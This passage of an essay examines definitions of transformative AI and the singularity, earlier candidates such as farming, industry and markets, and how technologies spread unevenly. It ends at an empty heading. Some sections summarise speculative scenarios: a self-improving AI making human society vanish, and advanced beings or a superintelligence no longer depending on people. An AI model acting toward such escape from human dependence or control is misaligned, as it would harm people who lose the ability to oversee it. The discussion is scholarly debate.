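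However, irreversibility alone doesn't make a change a transition. One of their examples of a change that is hard to undo is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and still standard although many people think other layouts would be better. Few would call that a transition in human affairs. Electricity differs from it in breadth, the number of areas of life that a change touches, and in extremity, the size of the change.

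Breadth in this sense means how many parts of life a technology changes, not how many people it affects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class nuclear weapons as narrow because they changed warfare and international relations but not most other parts of life. Yet those weapons threaten nearly everyone. A narrowly transformative technology could therefore alter the prospects of all humanity. Under the definition, a technology could also count as broadly transformative if it changed most aspects of life in only one country.

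Chace (2016) sets the threshold at machines doing anything people can do for money "cheaper, faster and better", which *The Economic Singularity* predicts will happen within a few decades. This is a stronger condition than Karnofsky's, because people whose present jobs disappear might find new ones, and they become unemployable only if machines are better at those as well.

It is also independent of growth. If machines replaced most workers at only slightly lower cost, output might hardly rise while most households lost their wages. Conversely, wages soared along with output in Nordhaus's simulation, which would be an economic singularity in his sense but not in Chace's.

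Chace thought mass unemployment would change the rest of society too. He doubted that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be enough, and thought people would need "an entirely new form of economy". He feared that a small minority would own most of the wealth, do all the economically active work, and eventually separate from everyone else "cognitively and physically too". The loss of work would be a disruption for the majority, while the move to a new economy would be a transition. If the minority did separate, it might go through a further transition without the majority.

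Hanson criticised the forecast in *On Economic Singularity*. He complained that Chace's main evidence that this time is different was a run of impressive recent advances, and that people had given the same reason in every earlier automation boom. Recent AI systems are much stronger than those Chace was writing about, so the evidence has changed. The definition does not depend on the forecast, because it would be just as clear if no economic singularity ever came.

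Later descriptions have not settled on a common threshold. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* reports that a survey of definitions by Maas found a recurring theme of irreversible changes "broad enough to impact all of society", which is stricter than "most important aspects". *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, written for a volume from a September 2025 conference at Stanford, focuses on scarcity and describes a shift from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce. It doesn't specify what share of jobs or output must change. If intelligence became abundant but something else, such as electricity or permission to build, held the economy back, the shift would be complete before most people noticed much difference.

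### Objections to these thresholds

The meaning of a definition that compares AI to the industrial revolution depends on disputed questions about that revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place it in Britain between the middle of the eighteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, but they also use the name for the growth that continued afterwards. "Comparable to the industrial revolution" could therefore mean comparable to what had happened in Britain by 1850, or to everything that has followed from it worldwide. They also report that there is no consensus on how much the steam engine contributed, and no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused a change of that size.

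Muehlhauser's graph partly addresses this, because one can measure how much health or income changed without knowing why. But it doesn't show when the Industrial Revolution ends, and the change looks far larger if the revolution continues to the present. The graph also doesn't help with the agricultural half of Karnofsky's comparison, since farming mostly began before there were records to plot. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply to the lack of a single cause by arguing that AI may be less like one technology than like a method that produces a cluster of them.

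Another complaint is that the cut-offs are arbitrary. A world where machines can do tasks worth 49 percent of world wages would look much like one where the figure is 51 percent. But the voting age is arbitrary too, and a fixed line is still useful when most cases fall well to one side of it. Two forecasters can bet on whether machines will pass the half-of-wages line, whereas they might never agree on what counts as "radical changes". It would still be a mistake to treat the line as a discovery about the world. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels reduce the problem, because a change that misses the top level still has a name, though each extra level adds another boundary to argue over.

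Biologists have not yet found a natural boundary for major transitions, though the phase-transition idea suggests there could be one, like the freezing point of water. West and colleagues say that the steps of a major transition may blend gradually into one another, without clear borders. Szathmáry discusses whether a "transitometer" could show that a lineage was 20 or 90 percent of the way through a transition. He thinks this might become possible if evolutionary transitions are shown to behave like phase transitions in physics.

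Permanence is harder to judge, because people have to wait to see whether a change lasts. Szathmáry says that nobody looking at an evolving population could predict whether its transition would be major or limited, and that this becomes clear only over evolutionary time. A test of practical irreversibility, meaning whether people could undo the change now, partly solves this problem. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that trying to get rid of electricity today would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, so there is no need to wait another century to judge that change. But the test works best for old technologies. In the first years of electric light, a town could have gone back to gas, so the test would not have identified a change that turned out to be permanent.

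Defining the levels by their *potential* avoids having to wait to see whether a change lasts. Muehlhauser likewise separates the time when an effect is more or less locked in from the time when it has happened. But potential is easy to claim, and a technology might qualify without having changed daily life. Judgments of permanence can also be wrong. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone seem to expect this, since one way to reach their highest level is to reverse a trend "previously thought of as practically irreversible".

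## Were agriculture, industry, writing and markets earlier singularities?

Farming has proved permanent. People have lived on it for thousands of years, and most of the eight billion alive today would starve without it. Changes that old make good test cases because archaeologists and historians can work out how fast they came, how far they spread and what happened to people who did not adopt them. Hanson counts farming and industry as singularities because each multiplied the growth rate of the whole economy. Others have proposed writing, firms, markets and government offices, for quite different reasons.

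### Farming

People took up farming separately in many parts of the world. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, reports at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently, and dates the earliest domestic cereals to between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* lists regions as far apart as China, the Andes and sub-Saharan Africa. Farming eventually reached almost everyone, but it began as unconnected local changes.

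The crops then spread slowly. People in Mexico began to domesticate maize about 9,000 years ago, but it took some 2,500 years to reach South America. Farming arrived in Scandinavia only about 6,000 years ago, according to *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*. People could also grow a crop for thousands of years before they depended fully on farming. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports domestic rice in South Asia 9,000 years ago but full dependence on farming only after 4,000 years ago. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unravelling domestication* that scholars have complained for nearly a century about sorting economies into foraging and farming, because many societies tended wild plants or combined several ways of getting food.

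In *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use*, the ArchaeoGLOBE Project (2019) pooled the knowledge of more than 250 archaeologists and concluded that foragers, farmers and herders had largely transformed the planet by 3,000 years ago. That is earlier than Earth scientists usually assumed, but at least eight thousand years after the first domestic cereals. The finding is about land and does not show what share of people were farming.

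In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson puts the switch to farming at "a few millennia" and stresses that this was far less than the time the hunting economy had taken to double once. Farming came suddenly by that standard, but no villager would have noticed a jump. When a population doubles every 900 years, a village of a hundred people gains about two people in a generation.

The evidence that farming raised population growth is fairly good. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes a comparison of 200 cemeteries, which suggests that births rose quite abruptly after people in the northern hemisphere took up farming. In the Levant, the estimated number of children per woman rose from 4.5 to 10. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared two independent kinds of evidence, the share of immature skeletons in cemeteries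 and the number of radiocarbon dates from each period. The share of immature skeletons tends to be higher when a population is growing, and more people leave more remains to date. Both kinds of evidence showed faster growth after farming arrived.

The size of the speed-up is less certain. Researchers disagree about how fast forager populations grew, as the title of *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* implies, and Hanson's figure of a 250-fold speed-up depends on that growth rate.

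The birth figures, combined with the farming era's slow population growth, imply that many people died young. A population holds steady when about two of each woman's children grow up and have children themselves. With growth of only 2 percent a generation, the number must have been barely above two. If a woman had ten children, nearly eight would have died young or never become parents, compared with two or three of a forager's four or five. This probably overstates the losses across the whole era, because the estimate of ten is for the Levant just after farming began, when growth may have been faster. Skeletons also suggest that farming worsened many people's health. In a number of regions, early farmers had more tooth decay and more signs of infection than the foragers before them, and they were often shorter.

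Some foragers remained after farmers arrived. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* fits a population model to radiocarbon dates from Denmark, Japan and Iberia, where the two groups lived side by side for a time. In the model, foragers begin to suffer noticeably when there are as few as one or two farmers for every ten foragers. Foraging lasted far longer elsewhere. When British settlers landed in Australia in 1788, its people still lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, and some of the Hadza in Tanzania do so today.

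Farming does not qualify as a singularity if everyone has to adopt the new technology, because some people still live by foraging twelve thousand years after farming began. The case for it is much stronger if a singularity only has to affect everyone, since the remaining foragers have lost most of their former land to farmers and herders.

### Industry

In Britain at the time, the industrial revolution looked much less like an explosion than it does on a graph of several thousand years. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the standard estimates of British growth, partly because the older figures had given too much weight to a few booming industries such as cotton. They estimated that the economy grew by 1 to 2 percent a year from about 1780 to 1830. Most of that was population growth, so income per head rose by roughly half a percent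 a year or less. At half a percent, income takes about 140 years to double. Later work by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, whose estimates go back to 1270, found that English incomes had risen intermittently long before the first cotton mills.

These revisions move the jump but do not remove it. Early industrial growth was unusual because it continued and then sped up, which nobody could have known in 1800. The economic historian Brad DeLong, whose output estimates Hanson used, writes in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) that before 1800 the economy worked much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning, and that a historian needed perhaps 500 years to see it change. He argues that the British industrial revolution opened up new possibilities between 1750 and 1870, and that the period from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns for how people are likely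 to live in future.

Countries went through the change at very different times. DeLong calculated that in 2013 only 10 percent of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year, and half of those people lived in countries where it was above $40,000. He thought at least a quarter of humanity still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had. He gave no source for this figure, and it can only be a rough guess. If it is roughly right, 1.8 billion people lived this way, more than the world's entire population in 1900.

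Many more people felt the effects of industry than worked in it. A woman in Bengal who spun cotton by hand could lose her living to Lancashire mills without ever seeing a steam engine. By the late nineteenth century, industry had probably affected most of humanity through trade and empire, but most people did not take part in industrial life until well into the twentieth century, if at all. The date when industry changed "all of humanity" can therefore differ by a hundred years or more, depending on whether this means that people were affected by industry or took part in it.

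Scholars also disagree about what kind of change the nineteenth century brought. In *Singularity or Aberration?*, the political scientists Musgrave and Nexon (2013) suggest two readings. The period may have been a Singularity, in which the takeoff of industry permanently altered how politics, culture and economics relate to one another. Or it may have been an aberration, in which Western Europe and its offshoots temporarily displaced the traditional centres of wealth and power. The second reading fits Europe's dominance better than it fits industry itself. China's recovery of its old economic weight would make European supremacy look temporary, but because China achieved that recovery by building factories, it would not make industry look temporary too.

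### Shalizi's claim that it is already over

The statistician Cosma Shalizi went further than Hanson and said the industrial revolution was *the* Singularity that science fiction places in the future. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, he wrote that it "was over by the close of 1918". He called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but defended it by checking off six supposed features of a singularity.

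Shalizi began with technology that grows exponentially but so unpredictably that long-term extrapolation fails "even when attempted by geniuses". He named no geniuses, but the physicist Albert Michelson is an example. The blog post *Prepare for the next singularity. It will change everything* quotes a passage Michelson wrote at the start of the twentieth century, before Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Michelson wrote that scientists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws and that new discoveries were very unlikely ever to replace them.

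Shalizi's second feature was a massive and disorienting change in human life, including people's ecology, mentality and social organisation. This is close to what Ulam and Kurzweil meant, and it is hard to deny that it happened in the industrial countries. The third was the end of age-old constraints of space and time. By 1918 a telegram could cross the Atlantic in minutes, whereas a letter had once taken weeks.

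The fourth feature, the fusion of humanity with machines, is the weakest match. A mill worker had to keep pace with her loom all day, but she left it at the mill when she went home. People who predict such a fusion usually mean something like a brain implant.

Shalizi also argues that the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, both created in the nineteenth century, are vast, inhuman systems for processing information and exercising control. He says they have a relentless "drive" to expand into more of the world. He settled on that word because "agenda" or "purpose" would make the systems sound too much like people. He wrote that they "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", although they never stop calculating.

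With that remark Shalizi gave up any claim to a singularity in Vinge's sense. His list includes the failure of prediction, the transformation of human life and a new form of organisation, but not the superhuman mind that Vinge called the essence of the matter. Someone who accepts all six points can still expect Vinge's singularity to happen later.

The date of 1918 is harder to defend than the list. Most people in China, India and Russia were still peasants then, so the Singularity could have ended in 1918 only if it did not have to include most of humanity. The date does not fit the growth figures either, since world output grew fastest around 1965. DeLong endorsed Shalizi's idea, but thought the new world was "only half-made", with most people still on the way to modernity. When he reposted the essay, he added an introduction in which he dated the singularity itself from 1776 to 1914 and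 wrote that "the transformation remains incomplete".

The two positions are compatible if "over" means that all the new ways of living existed somewhere by 1918, and "incomplete" means that they have not yet spread everywhere. DeLong seems to have meant something like this, since he wrote that the patterns are set. But then both the beginning and the end of a singularity are defined by what happens in the leading places.

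The case for an early end to the industrial revolution is strongest when it concerns daily life. Fabius Maximus, the blog that quotes Michelson, claimed that the revolution ended with the First World War, and a commenter objected that industry had continued to develop in much the same way. The blogger answered with the example of Bat Masterson, a gunfighter and lawman who was born on a farm with dirt floors in 1853 and died in 1921 as a sportswriter in a New York with telephones, cars and electric power. By contrast, the blogger thinks a television housewife of 1957 would have settled easily into an American home of 2017. But the blog's own evidence shows American productivity growth peaking in the 1940s, which supports the commenter. The comparison also works only for rich countries, since a farming family in China probably saw more change between 1957 and 2017 than Masterson did in his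 lifetime.

Shalizi no longer describes the Singularity as finished. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and the political scientist Henry Farrell write that it "began two centuries ago" and has been messier than anyone could have known. They place AI within a "Long Industrial Revolution" that is still under way. This account fits the evidence on the Singularity's reach much better than his earlier one.

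### Writing and printing

Hanson excludes writing because it did not change the growth rate of the farming era. Hall, who also measures a singularity by world growth, gives writing and printing a larger role. In his Foresight Institute essay, he describes each jump as a "ka-boom", in which the "ka" is a new way of handling information and the "boom" is its later physical effect. The ka for industry was the printing press and science, and the ka for farming was writing and what he calls proto-writing, such as cave pictures and tally marks. Computers and the internet are the ka of the jump he expects next.

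The dates do not fit this theory very well. The oldest known writing, from Mesopotamia, is a little over 5,000 years old, so it appeared about six thousand years after farmers began growing cereals. Proto-writing came too early, since people were painting caves tens of thousands of years before they farmed. Printing fits better, because Gutenberg's press came about three centuries before the first cotton mills and helped natural philosophers read one another's results. But China had printing centuries before Gutenberg, and no industrial revolution followed there. Printing may have been necessary for the jump, but something else must explain when and where it happened.

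Hanson's exclusion of writing is also less secure than it sounds. Growth could have sped up considerably after people began to keep accounts without this showing in the sparse estimates of ancient output, or in a curve that assumes steady growth throughout the farming era. The evidence shows at most that writing produced no jump on the scale of farming or industry.

Writing has a stronger claim to be an earlier singularity if the measure is what a mind can do. Hall argues that greater-than-human intelligence is easy to make, since a person with pencil and paper can multiply ten-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do unaided. Damien Sullivan made a similar argument in the 1998 discussion among Finney and colleagues. In his crude model, a mind thinks up possibilities, evaluates them and remembers them. Paper took over much of the remembering and computers some of the evaluation, which left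 people freer to think of new ideas. He expected machines to take over thinking of new ideas too, but saw no reason why the result should be explosive rather than merely exponential.

Writing, like industry, affected far more people than took part in it. For most of its history, only a small minority in any country could read, but illiterate people also paid taxes that scribes recorded and obeyed laws that judges looked up.

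### Firms, markets and bureaucracies

Sullivan titled another of his 1998 messages "been there, done that". He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, but companies make both. He concluded that people can already create "superintelligences capable of producing things our minds aren't big enough to grasp". The chief executive of such a company has an ordinary human mind, but she bases her decisions on more information processing than any human could do alone.

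Sullivan thought the market behaved like a liquid in which larger structures form and dissolve. For example, Americans built an enormous organisation to reach the moon, and when they could no longer support it, its companies and factories turned to other work. Language, money, writing and law make this possible because they allow strangers to cooperate for long periods. Sullivan concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, "the Singularity happened already. Or we're in it". He expected that linking people's brains directly would change individual lives beyond recognition, but that large organisations would keep doing the same kind of thing more efficiently.

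His argument uses Vinge's concession to Hanson that a superhuman might be much like a person with a vast unconscious. An executive with ten thousand staff preparing her decisions nearly fits that description. Vinge also listed large computer networks, together with their users, as a route to superhumanity, and it is not obvious why a network of clerks and filing cabinets would differ in principle.

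One of the scenarios Vinge listed in 1998 was Metaman, named after Gregory Stock's 1993 book about people and machines merging into a global superorganism. Vinge thought this scenario would probably have a very gentle takeoff. He recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference "figured this version had happened centuries ago". This objection is as old as the term "technological singularity", which Vinge, by his own account, first used that year.

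Shalizi, Farrell and DeLong have since worked out how such systems process information. Farrell and Shalizi start from the work of Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations, who held that people have too little mental capacity for the complexity of their world. Institutions make up for this by simplifying. When the price of copper rises, for instance, plumbers switch to plastic pipe without needing to know that a mine has flooded. Bureaucracies simplify through standards and statistics. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, DeLong (2025) calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems, while granting that they are not artificial intelligences in the usual sense.

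These writers have good grounds for calling markets and bureaucracies a new form of organisation. Farrell notes in *Shoggoths amongst us* (Crooked Timber, 2023) that until surprisingly recently, people might have been unable to work with someone from a village twenty miles away. He compares the local markets that merged into one market system to the cells of a slime mould. Farrell may not have had this in mind, but slime moulds fall short of a major transition partly because their cells can leave and live alone. Most people today probably could not survive outside the market system, so in this respect the market may be closer to a major transition than the mould is.

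Calling a firm superintelligent is much harder to justify. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass every person at every intellectual activity, but an organisation is better than its members only at work they can divide. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. Firms also do not show the runaway improvement Chalmers requires. Managers try to design better firms, and Sullivan stressed that firms can modify themselves, but after several centuries the best company is not as far beyond the early trading companies as a person is beyond a mouse.

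The firms Sullivan described were also unevenly distributed. He joked that the West resembled a region in one of Vinge's novels where physical laws permit more advanced technology than elsewhere. He thought mass literacy, trust and reliable contracts let the West (in which he included Japan) build complex companies that outsiders could understand but not copy, and that the area with these conditions expanded only slowly. This claim has held up poorly, as companies in South Korea, Taiwan and China now do some of the most complicated manufacturing in the world.

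### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Superhuman intelligence | Unpredictable to those living through it | Jump in world growth | New form of organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | No | Mainly for foragers who met farmers | Yes | Yes |
| Industry | No, unless its firms count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing | Doubtful | Doubtful | None visible | Yes, in states that kept records |
| Printing | Doubtful | Probably | None at the time | Doubtful |
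| Firms, markets and bureaucracies | Doubtful | Yes | Inseparable from industry | Yes |

The doubtful entries for intelligence depend on what counts as one mind. If a woman and her notebook count as one mind, that mind can do things no unaided person can. But then superhuman intelligence is thousands of years old, and Vinge's criterion excludes almost nothing. If only the woman counts, her notebook and the firm she runs are both tools.

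Early farmers could expect their grandchildren to live much as they did, although nobody could have foreseen cities. Gillis and colleagues connect control over food surpluses with complex societies and greater inequality, but these took a very long time to develop. Similarly, the first scribes could not have imagined a novel. But inventors seldom foresee the distant uses of what they invent, so unforeseen uses can't be enough to make an invention a singularity. Printing is a stronger candidate because its effects came sooner. Within a lifetime of Gutenberg's first books, Martin Luther's pamphlets were dividing the Church.

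Scholars have debated whether printing also produced a new form of organisation. Farrell and Shalizi mention Benedict Anderson and Ernest Gellner, who studied how print, schooling and the state enabled millions of strangers to see themselves as one nation. Printing was therefore only one of several causes.

Firms and markets are also unpredictable in the sense that people may not understand them even while living inside them. Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *Vico's Singularity*, treats current debates about the Singularity as footnotes to a much older confusion about huge systems that people built and may be unable to understand. In the growth column, modern firms and markets are hard to separate from industry because they expanded together with it. If they were among its main causes, the two rows describe parts of one event.

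### Whether the word still marks anything unique

If "singularity" applies to farming, filing cabinets and superintelligence, it may seem to mean no more than "big change". Fabius Maximus lists fire, farming, writing and the industrial revolution as singularities, and suggests that space travel and fusion power are among the things that might bring the next. That makes at least four so far, with no clear rule for what else counts. Ulam had written of a single approaching point in human history.

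A term can cover several events and still be useful. Geologists usually count five great mass extinctions, and the phrase keeps its meaning because they have a rough standard for what qualifies. Hanson also has a standard, which excludes fire and writing. Shalizi's list, too, was meant to describe one event. The word "singularity" loses its meaning mainly when someone combines these lists, counting farming for its growth, writing for its effect on thought and markets for their organisation.

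Using the earlier cases as precedents raises a more serious problem. Hanson treats the jumps to farming and industry as some of the few concrete guides to what a third might look like. Musgrave and Nexon conclude nearly the opposite, that if the nineteenth century was a Singularity, we may learn less from it about the present than other scholars suppose. Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different questions. Two past jumps in growth give us a little evidence about how another might unfold, but none about what a mind greater than any human's would do, because neither involved one.

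Farrell and Shalizi's comparison with markets has a similar limit. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi observes that the market, the corporation and the state "actually run on human beings". Workers can strike, officials can refuse an order and customers can stop buying, and each has at times halted a very large system. A machine that could design and build its successors without human help would not depend on people in this way. If both are called singularities, the word no longer conveys this difference.

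## Would it count if most of humanity took no part?

In his commentary for Hanson's 1998 discussion, the physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford predicted that "most of humanity won't take part" in a singularity and would barely be aware of it. He also thought that superhuman minds would depend on ordinary people, as markets and states do.

### Benford's argument

Benford first argued that every singularity becomes non-singular once "a simple resistive term" is added to the equation, and that there always is such a term. For example, if crowding slows growth by bL³, Kremer's equation L′ = cL² becomes L′ = cL² − bL³, and the population L stops growing at c/b. In human affairs, Benford expected the resistance to come from glitches and failures of power or support, which would interrupt any small group as it pulled away from the rest of humanity.

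He also thought that a group that did pull away would depend on everyone else. It would need the necessities of life and protection from neighbours he expected to be envious and angry. It could command physical power only by dealing with them. He concluded that a fraction of humanity could go "beyond view" without affecting the rest.

The resistive term removes the infinity but changes little else. If b is very small, c/b is enormous, and growth may continue for a long time before it levels off. The term also doesn't determine how many people take part. Benford's point about dependence seems to count against his own conclusion, because a group that needs other people's electricity has to buy it, bargain for it or take it, and the others will notice. They also can't be outraged by something they are barely aware of.

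Max More started from a similar premise in the same discussion but reached a quite different conclusion, expecting "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. This dependence would also spread its effects, because as the superintelligence became part of the world economy it would pull other activities along and slightly speed up the whole economy.

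In his reply to Benford, Vinge wondered what form the resistance would take, since some apparent barriers might be misconceptions. He disagreed only about whether the advanced beings would depend on those who stayed behind. He thought the advanced beings "would soon have their own infrastructure" and would not particularly need the others.

Vinge gave no argument for this, and it doesn't settle what would happen to everyone else. Beings with their own power stations might move somewhere people don't want to live, like Nielsen's superintelligence in its niche. Benford's conclusion would then be true, but for a reason he had rejected. If the beings stayed on Earth, they might want the land and energy that people use. People would be in a weaker position to object, because they could no longer withhold anything the beings needed.

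Benford seems to have thought that an event could be a singularity for the people in it even if they were few. He wrote of "those in the Singularity" as a fraction of humanity.

### "It happens to everyone"

Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in his 1998 commentary, listing as a fact about the Singularity that it "happens to everyone and it will happen to us". By "everyone" he meant every intelligent species in the cosmos that does not destroy itself first. He wrote that most members of most species do not accept the idea, "but their Singularity happens anyway".

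He described two stages. In the first, which might last a generation, a few enhanced minds would speed up progress while most people took no part. Wealth would rise, but societies would break down. Nobody would be consulted about the second stage, in which a self-improving AI would take off, perhaps in a fraction of a second, and human society would vanish.

Yudkowsky called these claims facts because, he said, English has no word for "informed guess". Nobody has observed another intelligent species, so the claim that a singularity happens to all of them depends on his reasoning about self-improving minds. Vinge distrusted that reasoning because he was so strongly drawn to it. He noted that many successful ideologies have presented their goal as both good and inevitable, whether or not their claims were true.

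On the mailing list with Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky parodied views much like Benford's. In his mock scripture, science-fiction authors who have watched the government botch the space programme conclude that few will enter the Singularity and that a lack of infrastructure will defeat them. The parody may explain why a novelist would find this view attractive, but it is not evidence that the view is wrong. Yudkowsky also parodied himself, writing that he exalted the Singularity because he loved intelligence.

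People can be affected by a change they take no part in, though Benford assumed otherwise. A hand-spinner in Bengal could lose her living to Lancashire mills without taking any part in industry. Vinge suggested that one sign of an approaching singularity would be lasting unemployment caused by technology, as opposed to jobs moving from one sector to another. People can also benefit without taking part. Few people under forty have been vaccinated against smallpox, but all of them live without the disease because earlier generations were vaccinated.

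### When groups drift apart

In a 1998 commentary, Sandberg asked whether different groups would diverge, perhaps until one small group held all the advanced technology. He argued that the differences would grow if technology built on itself faster than knowledge spread, because the leaders could pay for more of the scientists and engineers who would put them further ahead. He cited evidence that researchers in many developing countries could not afford important journals and seldom got their own papers into them.

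Trade works in the other direction. Suppose an advanced group can make either 100 chips or 100 tonnes of wheat in a day, while its neighbour can make either 1 chip or 10 tonnes of wheat. The advanced group gives up one tonne of wheat for each chip it makes, while the neighbour gives up ten. If a chip trades for between one and ten tonnes of wheat, both do better when the advanced group sells chips and buys wheat. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Sandberg thought it gave even a very advanced group a reason to trade, and to teach its customers. But the principle guarantees only that the neighbour does better with trade than without it, which may still not be enough to live on. Sandberg also conceded that people with advanced knowledge might exchange it mainly with one another.

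When research is published openly, even someone who has contributed little to science can read the latest papers and build on the whole community's work, sometimes skipping stages that took the pioneers years. Sandberg's example of rapid spread was the mobile phone. In the 1980s, when almost only the rich had one, Swedes nicknamed it the yuppie's teddy bear. By 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes had one, and it was no longer a status symbol. He used a similar comparison to dismiss the fear that gene therapy would create a genetic upper class. He argued that the differences would take generations to build up, and thought it highly unlikely that the therapy would spread that slowly.

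A group may also need to be a minimum size to keep advancing alone. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, and a project may need specialists from many fields. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to develop technology indefinitely is "somewhere between the entire world economy and the population of a small nation". If so, a few hundred people could not have the separate infrastructure that Vinge imagined. But the estimate depends on the specialists being human. If copies of a machine could do their work, the group might contain very few people, though it would still need mines, factories and electricity.

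Sandberg doubted that any technology would give its first owner practically unlimited power. The owner would need a technology that nothing could stop, including simple tactics such as hiding. The owner would also have to be far enough ahead to prevent rival projects, able to detect them, and clearly willing to use its power even against desperate opponents. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions because the United States could not stop other countries from building them. He expected that superintelligence would not meet them either, since competing groups and early prototypes would exist before anyone succeeded.

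### What a fifteen-year lag costs

How far behind a group falls depends on both how late it is and how fast the leaders are moving. If the leaders' technology doubles in power every D years, and another group reaches each level T years later, that group is behind by a factor of 2^(T/D). With a lag of 15 years and a doubling time of 15 years, the factor is 2. If the leaders begin to double every year and the lag stays the same, the factor becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768, even though the followers have not slowed down.

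The same arithmetic makes nuclear weapons a weaker precedent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. A four-year lead amounts to a factor of about 1.2 if technology doubles every 15 years, but 16 if it doubles every year. Competing groups and early prototypes would be less of a safeguard at the faster rate.

Technology might also spread without a fixed lag. For example, the followers might each year gain 5 percent of the difference between the leaders' level and their own. If the leaders are r times as advanced, the followers then grow by 5(r − 1) percent a year, and r settles at the value where both groups grow equally fast.

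| Growth at the frontier | Followers always 15 years late | Followers close 5 percent of the gap each year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 15 years | Behind by a factor of 2 | Behind by a factor of about 1.9 |
| Doubles every year | Behind by a factor of 32,768 | Behind by a factor of 21 |

At today's pace of growth, the two assumptions would be almost impossible to tell apart, but with yearly doubling they lead to very different outcomes. Under the second assumption, a wider gap leaves more to copy, so the followers end up only about four and a half years behind. A fixed lag seems more plausible where the delay comes from building power lines or training teachers, and a shrinking one where people can download the new technology. Sandberg thought that raising intelligence would speed up growth and might also speed up diffusion, so he would not say whether it would widen or narrow the gap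 between groups.

### Social shear

Divergence could also happen inside a single society. In September 1998, Finney suggested on the mailing list that laboratories might one day produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. He called the result "social shear", after the strain in a material when forces push its layers in opposite directions. Some people would move ahead as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together.

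Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this. There had always been far more ideas than people could implement, and growth had been limited by how fast they could absorb changes. If this limit holds, new ideas would pile up in laboratories and the world economy would grow much as before, so there would be no singularity in Hanson's sense. The size of the backlog still matters, though, because a society that takes 15 years to absorb an invention has always had 15 years' worth of unused ideas, and, as calculated above, those 15 years could produce many more ideas if laboratories sped up.

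Vinge thought that where people lived would matter much less. He expected new infrastructure to be so superior and so easy to install that people would adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. He imagined a "third-world" scattered through every country, perhaps "city block by city block", and expected acute social strains. Lorrey similarly forecast on the list that each nation would contain many civilisations, which would eventually be incomprehensible to each other. He said there would always be "niches and reservations" for those who fell behind.

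If Vinge and Lorrey are right, a technology could reach every country while most people took no part in it. National averages would then hide most of the inequality.

### How technologies have spread

Economists have measured how late technologies arrive in a country and how much people there go on to use them. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. Later studies found similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, which adds newer digital and energy technologies, gives 41 years.

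The lags behind these averages have shortened greatly over time. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) cites mean lags of 130 years for spindles, a technology from 1779, and 110 years for ships, which the data date to 1788. Telegraphs and railways often took many decades to reach a country, but computers and mobile phones took far less time. Farming and industry also spread unevenly, so even the largest changes have normally taken a long time to reach most of humanity.

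A lag of this kind ends when a technology is first used in a country, even if only a few people use it. A railway between the capital and a port ends the lag for railways, even if most villagers have never boarded a train. The figures therefore give the earliest date at which everyone could have taken part, but not the date by which everyone had.

How intensively a country uses a technology is more informative than whether it has arrived. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that rich and poor countries have converged in how long technologies take to reach them, but diverged in how intensively they use them. According to a passage quoted in *technologies and their diffusion* (2018), non-Western countries used technologies on average 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. Differences in lags and intensity together accounted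 for about 75 percent of the gap in income per head that opened between 1820 and 2000. Comin and Mestieri found that late arrival explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explained the divergence in the twentieth.

This evidence connects technology with national income, so it mainly concerns totals, the third reading of "all of humanity". It suggests that a technology's arrival alone does little to raise output. It is only loosely related to who takes part, because a few aluminium smelters can make a country's electricity use per head high even if many of its homes have no electric light.

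*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, gives a more hopeful picture. Countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per head, but within a typical technology they converged by about 4 percent a year, which halves a difference in roughly 17 years. For technologies developed since 1925, convergence was three times as fast, which shortens the half-life to about six years. The overall gap can persist even while countries converge on each technology, because new technologies keep appearing and rich countries tend to take them up first. Sandberg's comparison of two speeds applies here too, since even a half-life of six years would be very long if new technologies appeared every few months.

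### Who uses AI in 2026

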